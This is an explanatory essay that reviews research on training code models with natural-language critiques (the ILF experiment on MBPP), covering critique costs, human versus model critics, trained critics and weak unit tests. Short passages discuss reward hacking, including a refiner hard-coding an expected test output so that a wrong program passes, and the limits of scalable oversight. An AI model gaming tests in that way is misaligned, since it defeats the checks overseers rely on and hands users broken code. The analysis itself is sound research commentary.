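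Two problems remain. First, the critiques in these runs still came from people who had also repaired the program, and the authors had discarded any critique whose repair failed. A developer who collected only critiques would not have this check and would probably get worse ones. Second, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could solve many MBPP tasks without help. When one of them fixes a failed program, the knowledge may come from the critique or from the model, so a final model trained on the result may be learning from a stronger programmer. Running the same refiners without critiques would have separated the two effects. The authors had listed a refiner without critiques as an experiment to run "only if time permits", but they spent the time on the GPT runs instead.

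### Replication

No independent replication of the MBPP experiment is known. Chen and colleagues published their code and annotations, so others could repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds, or add the missing comparison with 128 human refinements, without new human annotation. Later projects such as *RefineCoder* (2025) also train code models with critiques and refinements, but they use newer models and a different training method, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the original scores.

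An exact repeat would mostly be of historical interest. In *Feedback Over Form*, two open models with 3 billion parameters, half the size of CodeGen-Mono 6.1B, solve 60% and 69% of 427 MBPP tasks without any help. These figures are not directly comparable with 26%, because the tasks are not the 100 in the ILF test set. But a base model of that strength would probably leave far fewer than 321 tasks unsolved after 30 attempts, so anyone repeating the experiment with one would have to find harder problems for the annotators to work on.

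## Does the critique add anything beyond test results and repeated sampling?

When a refinement passes its tests, the critique may not be the reason. The refiner could have found the bug on its own, or ignored the failed program and solved the task from scratch. Chen and colleagues at New York University checked for this by pairing each failed program with a critique of a different program, using CodeGen before any fine-tuning. With the right critique, its refinements had a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@10 of 13.8%. With an unrelated critique, the scores fell to 0.4% and 4.0%.

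The content of the critique therefore affects what the model writes, but this doesn't show that critiques help. A reviewer quoted in *"Learning from natural language feedback" review responses* objected that an unrelated critique may distract the model. If the critique says to return a tuple and the task asks for a number, a model that follows the critique will spoil a repair it might otherwise have got right. The reviewer thought a fairer control would give the model no critique, or only an instruction such as "Fix the code", though they expected the right critique to do better in that comparison too.

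The researchers replied that they wanted to know whether the model was using the content of the critique. They also worried that a prompt without a critique would be shorter. A language model does some computation for every token, so a longer prompt gives it more computation, and this alone could produce a difference. It seems they could have fixed the length problem by filling the space with text that doesn't describe the bug, such as a second copy of the task description.

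A bigger limitation is that Chen and colleagues report the shuffled test only for the untrained model. The refinements in ILF's training data came from the fine-tuned refiner, whose pass@1 was 19%. This refiner could have learned to follow critiques from its 44 training examples, but it could also have learned what small repairs to CodeGen's programs usually look like, which would help even without a critique. Repeating the shuffled test on this refiner would have shown how much of the 19% depended on the critiques.

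### What more sampling would have solved

The experiment also lacks a control for repeated sampling. The untrained model had failed every training task 30 times, but some of those failures were probably bad luck. Suppose it solves a task 3% of the time. The chance of 30 failures in a row is $0.97^{30}$, or about 40%, so the task could easily end up in the training set. Another 30 samples would then have about a 60% chance of including a correct solution, without any critique.

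Most of the training tasks were probably harder than this. Nijkamp and colleagues tested the same model on the hand-checked MBPP tasks, also at a temperature of 0.8, and measured 64.2% pass@10 and 76.8% pass@100. If the score rises by the same amount each time the number of samples doubles, it is about 70% after 30 samples and 74% after 60. The second 30 samples would then solve about 13% of the tasks that the first 30 missed. Chen and colleagues' scores on the full MBPP rise more slowly, from 63% with 10 samples to 67% with 30, and suggest that the second 30 would solve about 8%.

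The share solved by resampling could be higher among the annotated tasks, because annotators skipped the programs that looked hardest to fix. But even if every newly solved task were annotated, the share would be only about 21%. The refiner solved 61% of its tasks in 30 attempts, so resampling would have matched at most about a third of its success.

The same calculation for one and ten further samples gives a rough idea of the missing control for the untrained model:

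| What the untrained model had | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Failed program and its own critique | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| Failed program and an unrelated critique | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| Task description only (rough estimate) | 0.4–1.0% | 3–9% |

By these estimates, the right critique at least doubles the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but the fivefold gap in the shuffled test may overstate its value. Some of the advantage may also come from the failed program, which an annotator had picked from ten as easy to fix. Replacing the critique with "Fix the code" would have separated the program's effect from the critique's.

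The most important missing comparison for the final model is with a model fine-tuned on the correct programs that ILF discards. The base model solved about two thirds of MBPP tasks at least once in 30 samples, so Chen and colleagues probably already had passing programs for more than 400 of the 664 tasks in the training range. They could have used these for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which would have covered more than five times as many tasks as ILF and required no annotation.

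It is hard to guess which model would have scored higher. The discarded programs solve easier tasks, so training on them would have taught the model little it could not already do. But it might have made the model more reliable on tasks it solved only some of the time, which is enough to raise pass@1.

### Repair with and without a critique

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) ran something close to the reviewer's control in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, using newer models and a wider range of tasks. They collected answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult user requests, including software problems, maths questions and logic puzzles. They then had another model plant an error in each answer. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive users loses its condition and deletes all users. Finally, they asked a model to improve the faulty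 answer, with or without a comment on the error.

Gemini 3 Flash fixed the planted error 95.6% of the time with the comment and 86.3% without it. The comment helped Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, far more, raising its rate from 42.7% to 77.9%.

These figures probably overstate how well models repair programs without a critique in a setting like ILF's. Most of o3's answer was presumably right apart from the planted error, which makes the error easier to find, whereas ILF's training tasks were hard for the base model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a model judge whether each error was gone, instead of running unit tests. Its judgments agreed well with human ones on the planted errors (Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They again found large gains when they repeated the experiment with complaints from real conversations, but the kappa there was only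 0.24, so those results are less reliable.

The study also suggests why some earlier work found user feedback unhelpful. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the planted error only when given the comment, and asked a stronger model which revision was better. It preferred the corrected one just 54.6% of the time. A researcher who relied on such a judge could conclude that the comments were useless. Unit tests don't have this bias, so code is a good domain for measuring the value of a critique.

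### Repair against fresh sampling at equal cost

Even if critiques improve repairs, a developer may do better by sampling new programs. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared self-repair with independent sampling. In self-repair, a model writes a program, receives the error message, explains what went wrong and writes a new version. They counted each first attempt and each repair as one sample, and compared pass rates for the same total number of samples. The tasks came from HumanEval and from APPS, a collection of harder problems, from introductory exercises to programming competitions.

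With 10 first attempts and one repair of each, GPT-4's pass rate on APPS was 1.05 times that of 20 independent samples. With 2 first attempts and 10 repairs of each, it was 0.97 times that of 22 independent samples. The largest relative gains were 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, while GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS overall. The general pattern was the same when Olausson and colleagues compared the methods by token count, which includes the text of the critique.

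The gains from repair are small partly because it works best on easy tasks, where a fresh attempt is also likely to succeed. Varied first attempts mattered more than repeated repairs, probably because a larger set of attempts is more likely to include a program that is nearly right. ILF's annotators also looked for a nearly right program when they chose which failed one to repair.

In these runs, each model wrote its own critiques. When a stronger model wrote them instead, repair beat independent sampling at every budget. On HumanEval, 9.1% of Code Llama's repairs passed with its own critiques, 20.1% with critiques from GPT-3.5 and 39.3% with critiques from GPT-4. However, the comparison counts only programs, not the stronger model's critiques, and a developer with access to GPT-4 could have asked it for the program instead.

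The best evidence that the critique itself matters comes from a small experiment by Olausson and colleagues. They took 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong and collected four critiques of each, two from GPT-4 and two from human participants, nearly all of them graduate students. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs for each critique. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's critiques and 52.6% of the time with the human ones. Both GPT-4 and the participants had access to the error messages, so the human advantage came from a better explanation of the failure. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 critiques were clearly inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones.

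The critique's effect varied widely between programs, which the averages don't show. It made almost no difference for 17 of the 40 programs. For nine of these, no repair passed with any critique, and for the other eight, at least 23 of the 25 repairs passed with every critique. But for eight other programs, neither of GPT-4's critiques led to more than two passing repairs, while the better human critique led to at least 18. For one program, all 25 repairs passed with one participant's critique and none passed with the other's. The refiner and the program were the same in both cases, so the wording of the critique must have decided the outcome.

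The sample was small, and most of the tasks were introductory. Olausson and colleagues did not record how long people spent on each critique, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra repairs were worth the effort. The experiment does show that, for some programs, more samples from the same refiner are a poor substitute for a good critique.

### Error messages as a cheaper kind of text

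A Python interpreter also produces text about a failed program, at almost no cost. *LETI* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on this text directly. Each training example starts with a marker that labels the program as correct or buggy, followed by the task, the program the model wrote and any error message. According to *LeTI* (2023), the first version of the paper, the error text appears only when the program fails. The method has no refiner and keeps failed programs in the training data, whereas ILF trains only on programs that pass.

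On MBPP, Wang and colleagues compared training on error messages with training on the correct/buggy label alone. The error messages led to better programs, and the model needed fewer than half as many training updates to reach the same performance. The method also outperformed a baseline fine-tuned on reference solutions, though it used none itself. So text can add to a pass/fail result during training even when no person or model has interpreted the failure.

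An error message contains less information than a good critique. If a program crashes, the message gives the error type and line. If the program runs but gives a wrong answer, the message can at most report the input, the output and the expected output. If the task is to add the three lowest positive numbers in a list, for example, it could report that −4, 0, 5, 6, 9 gave 1 instead of 20. The refiner would still have to work out that the program should have skipped the zero and the negative number, which the human critique states outright.

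For some MBPP tasks, though, that one failing example may be most of what the refiner needs. When a critique mainly passes on a requirement from the two tests the refiner could not see, an error message could supply the same information without anyone having to write a critique. Chen and colleagues did not try error messages in place of critiques, and Wang and colleagues compared error messages with pass/fail labels, so neither experiment shows how much an explanation adds to seeing a failed test.

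### When the refiner fails to use a good critique

Even a correct critique may not lead to a passing program. Chen and colleagues found that the more bugs a critique addressed, the less often their fine-tuned refiner produced a passing program. In a sample of 50, the human critiques addressed 1.8 bugs on average. They suggest splitting a critique into steps and giving the refiner one step at a time. That would help if the refiner loses track of long instructions, but there could also be a simpler explanation: programs with more bugs are harder to repair. Comparing whole and split critiques of the same programs would distinguish the two explanations.

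In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the problem under nearly ideal conditions. A model answered a question, and if it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a critique using the correct answer and, where available, a worked solution. The model then tried again, up to ten times. The tasks covered maths, science and general knowledge, but not programming. The strongest model tested was Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, from early 2025.

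Jiang and colleagues directly tested whether a critique adds anything to a pass/fail result and repeated attempts by running the same procedure with the critique replaced by "The answer is wrong!" On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with written critiques, 26.7 percentage points higher than with the bare verdict. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the difference was 10.6 points. Some of this improvement may come from leakage, because the critic could still reveal intermediate steps from the worked solution even though the final answer was masked.

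Even so, every model levelled off below the score it would have reached by using all the critiques correctly. On the AIME problems, the best models were still 15 to 25 points short. Jiang and colleagues had another model classify the problems that the two versions of Claude still got wrong after ten attempts. Depending on the task and the version, 63% to 100% of these failures came from not following a clear and accurate critique. Most of the others came from a bad critique. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked.

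The researchers sampled 25 answers at a higher temperature and discarded any the model had already given. This raised scores, but they still fell short of the target. The researchers looked for causes and found no clear link with the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Newer models may have less trouble, at least with simple errors, since Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the planted ones.

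ILF can work even if the refiner often fails to apply critiques, because it needs only one passing refinement per task and further attempts are easy to generate. But it gets no usable refinement when every attempt fails, as happened with 50 of the 128 hand-checked critiques in the MBPP experiment. Jiang and colleagues propose fine-tuning as the most promising way to make models better at incorporating critiques. ILF's refiner may be an early example, if its improvement after fine-tuning came from better use of the critiques.

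## Who should write the critiques: people, stronger models or the model itself?

In the MBPP experiment by Chen and colleagues at New York University, people wrote clearly better critiques than an OpenAI model did. However, the people had more information, and the model dates from 2022. Newer models can learn from test results alone to write useful critiques. Human critiques are expensive, and there is little evidence that writing one takes less work than repairing the program.

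### What the human critiques cost

Chen and colleagues hired annotators through Surge AI, a data-labelling company. The annotators saw the task description, all three unit tests, the failed programs and, for each one, a test it had failed.

The instructions include a worked example where the task is to find the elements that two tuples (fixed sequences of values) share. The failed program returns a set instead of a tuple, and raises an error if the tuples differ in length. The sample critique begins, "The logic is mostly correct, but the function returns the wrong type." It then recommends converting the result to a tuple, and returning an empty tuple instead of raising the error.

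The repaired program passes all three tests but is still wrong. Given (1, 2) and (2, 3, 4), it returns an empty tuple, although both contain 2. The tests don't reveal this because they only use tuples of equal length. So the sample answer that annotators were supposed to imitate has a bug that comes from the critique.

An annotated sample took 27 minutes on average and cost $23. The quickest tenth took 4 minutes or less, and the slowest tenth 43 minutes or more. At that price, the 172 critiques behind ILF cost about $4,000, or roughly $50 for each of the 78 programs in the final training set. These figures overstate the cost of the critiques alone, because the payment also covered choosing a program and repairing it, but they leave out any samples that the researchers paid for and then rejected.

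### Is a critique less work than a repair?

Chen and colleagues assume that writing a critique is often faster than writing a corrected program. They didn't time the two tasks separately for code, but they did time the equivalent tasks for summaries. Annotators took 61.5 seconds to choose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, then 182.5 seconds to critique a third summary, and finally 195.5 seconds to write an ideal one.

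The researchers say this is expected because criticising is usually easier than doing. But the critique saved only 13 seconds, or 7%, and they give a margin of about 6 seconds on each figure. If these margins are standard errors, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors and could well be due to chance.

Writing the ideal summary probably looked quicker than it was, because by then annotators had already read the post and thought about what a summary should contain. But the critiques were also easier to write than critiques of code. Annotators had to name only the summary's most important shortcoming, as briefly as possible, whereas the code annotators had to explain what was wrong and how to fix it.

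The assumption that critiques save work looks weak for MBPP. The annotators picked programs that needed only small edits, and the median reference solution in MBPP is five lines long, while the average human critique was 69 words. For the task about the three lowest positive numbers, the critique was two sentences and the repair was one short line. An annotator who can explain such a fix already knows what code to write. Critiques might save much more work on a long program, where one sentence could describe changes in a dozen places, but MBPP has no such programs.

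It also matters which people write the critiques. Scheurer and colleagues wrote the 100 critiques for their 2022 summarisation study themselves, and the resulting model beat the OpenAI model that had produced the first drafts. When Chen and colleagues repeated this with 100 critiques from paid annotators, their model did worse than the OpenAI model. They suspect the earlier critiques more often conveyed what a better summary should include. The writer mattered for code too. In Olausson and colleagues' experiment, two participants critiqued the same program, with opposite results.

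### The comparison with InstructGPT

Chen and colleagues tested whether people were needed by having OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which they call InstructGPT, write both the critiques and the refinements. They gave it one or two worked examples in the prompt, then fine-tuned CodeGen on its refinements. The fine-tuned model's pass@1 was 19% with one example and 25% with two, compared with 26% for CodeGen before fine-tuning and 36% for ILF with human critiques.

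The researchers had InstructGPT criticise failed programs from 50, 100 and 200 tasks. They describe the gains from more critiques as modest, and none of these runs matched the model trained with human critiques.

One of the examples they print shows how far apart the critiques could be. The task is to count how often each tuple occurs in a list and to add the count to the end of the tuple. If (6, 5, 8) occurs three times, the result should include (6, 5, 8, 3). The core of the failed program is this loop:

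```python
for key, val in counter.items():
    temp = (key, val)
    res.append(temp)
```

The code produces ((6, 5, 8), 3), a tuple inside another tuple. The human critique explains that `key` is a whole tuple when the task calls for the values inside it, and adds that "you need the asterisks to get the values". This is right, since `(*key, val)` unpacks the inner tuple. InstructGPT missed the error and wrote, "The function works as intended."

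Chen and colleagues also read 50 critiques from each source and tagged the bugs that each one addressed. The word counts below come from the full dataset:

| | Human | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs addressed, on average | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Words, on average | 69 | 24 |
| Critiques about logic | 30% | 46% |
| Critiques about formatting | 36% | 14% |
| Critiques saying that no fix was needed | 0% | 14% |
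| Unrelated critiques | 0% | 8% |

Some of InstructGPT's other critiques only restated the task. For example, its critique of a faulty program for recognising magic squares was that the function should return whether the matrix is a magic square.

The comparison favours people partly because the researchers had checked the human critiques and discarded any that were incorrect, while they don't mention a similar check for InstructGPT's. If the 50 human critiques came from the checked set, as seems likely, the two zeros in the human column are partly a result of that check.

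Second, the annotators knew which test the program had failed. InstructGPT's prompt contained the task description, with one example, and the failed program, but not the test results. A critic who has seen a failed test is unlikely to write "Great job!", as InstructGPT did for one program. But the missing test results don't explain every mistake. In the tuple task, the example in the prompt included the expected output, so InstructGPT could have worked out that the program was wrong.

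Olausson and colleagues found that people also wrote more useful critiques than GPT-4 when both saw the same error messages, at least in 2023.

The fine-tuning scores are harder to interpret, because the InstructGPT runs replaced both the critic and the refiner. The drop from 36% to 25% could come from worse critiques, a different style of refinement, or both. With human critiques and GPT-3.5 as the refiner, the final model scored 34%, which suggests that the critiques mattered. But GPT-3.5 was a different model from InstructGPT, so the change of refiner could also explain some of the difference. The researchers could have settled this by giving InstructGPT the human critiques. The exact scores also call for caution, because adding a second worked example to the InstructGPT prompt changed the final score by 6 points.

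### Critics that learn from test results

Chen and colleagues expected the gap between human and model critiques to narrow as models improved. One obstacle was the lack of an inexpensive way to tell good critiques from bad ones. In *Coffee-Gym*, Chae, Kwon and colleagues addressed this by giving a critique to a model, having it revise the program, and scoring the critique by how the revised program did on unit tests. They also collected a dataset of edits people had made while solving coding problems, with human critiques of the faulty versions. They released it in November 2023, according to their project page, *An Environment for Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Feedback on Erroneous Code*.

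Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic on this kind of score without any human critiques. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used a second, fixed copy as the generator, which writes and revises the programs. The training data was 18,820 competition problems with tests.

In the first stage, the researchers ran each program and gave the critic a hint based on the result. If the program failed some tests, the hint contained the error message and the failed test case. If it failed all of them, the hint was to start from scratch. If it passed, the hint was to say so briefly. The researchers then fine-tuned the critic to write the same critiques without the hints.

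In the second stage, the critic writes a group of different critiques of the same program, and the generator revises the program once for each critique. A critique gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its revision passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The critic then learns from

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight critiques lead to a passing program, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is about 0.43. The two successful critiques get a score of about 1.7 and the other six about −0.6, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the critic learns nothing from that program. Training therefore concentrates on programs for which the wording of the critique decides the outcome.

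Xie and colleagues tested the critic on CodeContests, a collection of difficult competition problems. After training, it no longer had access to test results. The table gives percentages of all programs, before and after revision:

| Source of the critique | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Final pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | – | 7.88 |
| Raw test results, no critique | 2.42 | 1.33 | 8.97 |
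| Untrained model | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Untrained model with test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76 |
| Critic after the first stage | 3.52 | 3.03 | 8.36 |
| Critic after both stages | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76 |
| The same critic, three rounds | 8.12 | 0.85 | 15.15 |

In the third row, a model criticised its own work without help and broke nearly as many programs as it fixed. Given the test results, the same untrained model did as well overall as the fully trained critic did without them.

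Only the first column matters for ILF, because ILF revises only programs that have already failed, so it can't break correct ones, and the tests remove revisions that fail. Training doubled the critic's score in this column, from 2.30 to 4.73. But a developer running ILF already has the test results and could show them to an untrained critic, which scores 3.88, less than one percentage point below the trained critic. The obvious next step would be to give the trained critic the test results as well.

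The problems were also very hard for this model. Even the trained critic's first round of critiques led to fixes for only about one in twenty of the failed programs. A developer using the critic to collect refinements would need many tasks or several attempts at each one.

Xie and colleagues used the critiques to revise programs but did not fine-tune the generator on the revisions. Their results therefore support using a trained critic in ILF's third step, but don't show how much the final model would improve.

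*Critique-Coder* (2025) comes closer to making the model its own critic. It uses reinforcement learning to train a code model with 4 billion parameters, partly on writing programs and partly on judging whether given solutions are correct. On LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, the model scored 59.0, compared with 56.6 after reinforcement learning on writing programs alone and 54.2 for the starting model. Training only on judging did worse than training only on writing, so practice at criticism seems to be a useful supplement to programming practice but a poor substitute for it. The paper attributes the weaker result to the mismatch between writing critiques and writing solutions.

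None of this evidence shows how today's models compare with people as critics, and Chen and colleagues' hand comparison is out of date. A current model would probably write an accurate critique for most MBPP failures, especially if its prompt included the test results. It could also solve most of those tasks itself, which creates a different problem.

### When the stronger model supplies the program

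A strong model that writes the refinements may simply supply its own solutions, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have done in the ILF runs. Fine-tuning on those solutions is *distillation*, or training one model on another's output, and any gain from it would not be evidence that critiques are useful.

In the InstructGPT runs, Chen and colleagues noticed that the model's refinements were often correct even when its critiques were not. Unit tests can't catch these incorrect critiques, because the refined programs are correct.

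A rough estimate of the problem's size needs only two numbers: the refiner's success rate without a critique, $p_0$, and its success rate with one, $p_c$. If critiques never turn a success into a failure, the share of successful refinements that the refiner would have produced anyway is

$$\frac{p_0}{p_c}.$$

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured both numbers for two models in their repair experiment. The share is 42.7/77.9, or 55%, for Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, and 86.3/95.6, or 90%, for Gemini 3 Flash. The shares would probably be lower for real errors on hard tasks, but one would expect less of a stronger refiner's output to depend on the critique, as happens here.

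This is less of a problem in the main ILF run than in the runs with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The refiner in the main run was a copy of the base model fine-tuned on 44 human repairs, so it could not pass on a stronger model's habits. Anything new in its refinements had to come from the critiques, those 44 repairs or lucky sampling.

Copying another model's correct programs also doesn't guarantee a gain. Training CodeGen on InstructGPT's refinements didn't improve its pass@1. So the possibility of copying is mainly a reason to doubt experiments in which a strong model writes the refinements and the final model improves.

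A stronger model can pass on its solution through the critique as well. The annotators' instructions limit this by banning full lines of code, but a critic can still describe an algorithm so completely in words that the refiner only has to transcribe it. Even the remark about asterisks nearly spells out the line. Xie and colleagues' reward has no such limit, since it depends only on whether the revised program passes. In their main experiment, the critic and the generator started as the same model, so the critic wasn't a stronger programmer at the outset. However, the critic received extra training on 18,820 problems and might have learned to solve some problems that the generator couldn't.

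Developers who use a strong model as the critic can test for copying by fine-tuning two more models for comparison. They train one on revisions that the same refiner makes to the same programs without critiques, and the other on the strong model's own solutions to the tasks. If the model trained with critiques beats both, the critiques have added something. If it only matches the model trained on the strong model's solutions, the developers could have used those solutions and skipped the critiques.

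### Is this a form of scalable oversight?

*Scalable oversight* is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that are hard for people to do or check. Chen and colleagues call ILF "a weak version of scalable oversight". They argue that people can improve a model just by evaluating its work, without writing demonstrations, and rely on the model's own ability for the rest of the work.

People can write the critiques while models write the corrected code. When GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote the refinements, training used no human-written programs except any in the prompt's two worked examples, and the final model still improved. The annotators still had to find the fault and explain how to fix it, which takes most of the knowledge needed to write the program, so "just by evaluating" understates their job.

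The MBPP experiment also can't show that ILF works when the overseer knows less than the model. Its tasks are meant for beginners, and every annotator whose critique entered the dataset had also repaired the program, so they could do the whole job themselves. They also knew from the unit tests that the program was faulty. When oversight is difficult, people may have no reliable tests and may not notice that anything is wrong.

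The trained critic is a closer match in one respect, because it helped a stronger model than the one it had trained with. Xie and colleagues paired it with GPT-4o, and its critiques raised GPT-4o's pass@1 on CodeContests by up to 23.5% in relative terms. They compare this to weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one. The result is encouraging, but the critic had specialised in competition problems, so it may have been at least as good as GPT-4o at finding faults in them. It also learned from unit tests, which supplied a correct verdict on every revision, so a critic for work that nobody can test would have to learn from something else.

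Chen and colleagues also expect automated critiques to be attractive because the learning signal is "process-based rather than outcome-based": it concerns how the model does the work, not only whether the result is right. Such signals can reduce reward hacking, where a model earns its reward without doing the task. A critique addresses the code itself, but in ILF the model trains on refinements that pass the tests and never receives the critique. A refinement that passes by a trick therefore enters the training data, even if the critique described a proper solution.

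## How are refinements filtered, and which wrong programs get through?

In the MBPP experiment, a refinement could enter the training data if it passed its task's three unit tests. Stricter tests of similar code suggest that 6% to 15% of passing programs are still wrong, and the share is probably higher on the hard tasks that ILF uses.

### The filters in order

Chen and colleagues at New York University selected their training programs in five steps:

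1. Keep only tasks that the base model failed 30 times out of 30.
2. Drop tasks where no failed program looks easy to fix.
3. Drop annotations with an incorrect critique, a repair that fails a test, or an edit distance of at least half the longer program's length.
4. Keep only the model-written refinements that pass every test.
5. Draw one of these per task at random.

The third step can reject even small repairs when the program is short. In the repair that makes a function add up the three smallest *positive* numbers, the one inserted line is 36 of the 108 characters in the repaired program. With a second inserted line of the same length, the insertions would have made up exactly half of the program, and the researchers would have discarded the repair.

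Unlike human refinements, model-written ones had no limit on how much they could change the original program. No step checks whether they follow the critique either, so a program written from scratch could still become a training example. The fine-tuned refiner probably wrote few such programs, because it was trained on 44 human repairs that all made small changes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were given only two worked examples, so they may have rewritten more.

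### Which tasks drop out

The second and third steps removed 39% of the tasks that the base model failed, and the refiner never repaired 39% of the tasks it attempted. Therefore, only about 37% of the tasks that the base model failed contribute a training program.

Filtering mostly removes programs that needed large repairs, so the 78 remaining programs over-represent tasks where the base model had made one or two local mistakes. The final model is therefore trained on fewer examples of tasks where the base model's whole approach was wrong, which are the tasks where it most needs help.

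The random draw partly counteracts this tendency. A task contributes one program whether one or 25 of its 30 refinements pass, so the easiest repairs don't crowd out the others. But if the only passing refinement is wrong, the task contributes a wrong program.

### Why a passing program can be wrong

The faulty version of the three-smallest-numbers program passes the test in its task description, which uses only positive numbers. If the two hidden tests had also used only positive numbers, the program would have passed all three and nobody would have asked for a critique.

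Errors of this kind also get past larger sets of tests. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia et al., 2023) describes a task from HumanEval, which averages about ten tests per task. The function should return the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorts the elements and then converts the result to a set, which doesn't preserve their order. The program passed because the order happened to come out right on HumanEval's inputs.

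A refiner could also hard-code an answer. The task description includes one of the three tests, so the refiner could add a line that returns 37 whenever the input is the list in the example. *PaT* (2026), a paper on code generation, warns that MBPP's original prompts contain the tests used for scoring, which can leak answers to methods that select or refine programs. Showing the refiner only one test reduces this risk, but a critique could still reveal a hidden test's expected output. There is no evidence that the refiner hard-coded answers, and a model trained on small human repairs seems unlikely to have done it often.

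Some tests are wrong, so they reject correct programs and accept only those with a matching mistake. The EvalPlus team, which builds stricter versions of benchmarks, kept only 399 of the 427 hand-checked MBPP tasks to ensure that each was well formed. Most of the 974 tasks in the ILF experiment had not even been checked by hand. Tasks with faulty tests are also more likely to get through ILF's first filter, because a good model fails them every time.

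### What stricter tests find

Liu and colleagues created EvalPlus to measure how many wrong programs get past a benchmark's tests. They showed ChatGPT a task's reference solution and some existing tests, and asked for new inputs that would expose mistakes. They then automatically made many small changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Finally, they ran each generated program on all the inputs and compared its output with the reference solution's.

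EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval task from 9.6 to 764. Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass@k was between 19.3% and 28.9%, depending on $k$. Some models changed rank, and a few of the benchmark's reference solutions turned out to be wrong.

The team later produced MBPP+, which has 35 times as many tests as MBPP. The first two columns of numbers below come from an undated copy of EvalPlus's leaderboard data, in which each model writes one program per task. We can derive the last two columns from them if we assume that a program is correct if and only if it passes MBPP+.

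| Model | Passes original tests | Passes MBPP+ | Share of passing programs that are wrong | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-6B | 50.4% | 42.6% | 15% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.5% | 69.7% | 16% | 42% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83.5% | 70.7% | 15% | 44% |

These figures probably overstate the problem. According to the EvalPlus release notes, the team later removed 21 broken tasks from MBPP+ and expected scores to rise by about 4 percentage points. If each of those tasks had made a correct program look wrong, the true share of wrong programs among those that passed would be about 6% for CodeGen, instead of 15%, and about 10% for GPT-4-Turbo.

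In this data, about 15% of the programs that pass the original tests are wrong, and this holds for all three models. A stronger model writes fewer wrong programs, but a larger share of them fail only on unusual inputs that three tests are likely to miss, and the two effects cancel out. The original tests caught 86% of CodeGen's wrong programs but only 56% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Switching to a stronger refiner will therefore produce more passing refinements, but not necessarily a larger share of correct ones among them.

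### How many surviving refinements are wrong?

The leaderboard covers easy and hard tasks alike, whereas ILF uses only tasks that the base model failed 30 times. This makes a difference because the share of wrong programs among the survivors depends on the refiner as well as on the tests. If a share $c$ of the refinements is correct, and the tests reject a share $r$ of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones, then

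$$\text{share of survivors that are wrong} = \frac{(1-c)(1-r)}{c + (1-c)(1-r)}.$$

Suppose the tests reject 90% of wrong refinements, which is within the 86% to 95% range that the CodeGen figures imply, depending on how one treats the broken tasks. If 19% of refinements are correct, then out of 1,000, the 190 correct ones pass along with 81 of the 810 wrong ones, so about 30% of the programs that pass are wrong. Now suppose a weaker refiner gets only 5% right. Then 50 correct programs and 95 wrong ones pass, so about 66% of the programs that pass are wrong.

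The fine-tuned refiner's pass rate in the MBPP experiment was 19%, which includes any wrong programs that passed the tests. For example, if 190 of 1,000 refinements pass, and 10% of the wrong ones pass, then only 100 of the 1,000 are correct. The other 90 that pass are wrong, which is 47% of the 190.

That estimate is probably too high. If every wrong refinement had an independent 10% chance of passing, a task would have at most a 4% chance of failing 30 times in a row. About five of the 128 tasks would then have ended without a passing refinement, but 50 did. So the tests for many tasks must reject nearly every wrong program, and the false passes must be concentrated in tasks with weak tests. If the 10% chance applies only to the 78 tasks with a passing refinement, about a quarter of the passing refinements are wrong.

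Running the MBPP+ tests on the 78 training programs would replace these guesses with a count of wrong programs, at least for the tasks MBPP+ includes. Retraining without the wrong programs would show how much harm they do. The harm may be small, since a program that fails only on an empty list is still mostly correct.

Sampling more refinements per task increases the number of tasks with at least one passing refinement, but some of the added tasks are ones the refiner can't really solve. Each extra sample is another chance to produce a wrong program that the tests miss.

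### Training a model to write better tests

Many programming tasks come without tests, so a developer using ILF on them has to get tests elsewhere. A model can write them, but if it misunderstands the task, its program and tests may contain the same mistake. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug that appears only when a list is empty. A model that overlooks this case may repair and test the code only for non-empty lists, then conclude that the bug is gone.

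In ExecCritic, one model writes a test from the bug report without seeing any proposed repair. A second model repairs the code and can't change the test. ExecCritic accepts a test only if it fails on the original, buggy code, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the bug.

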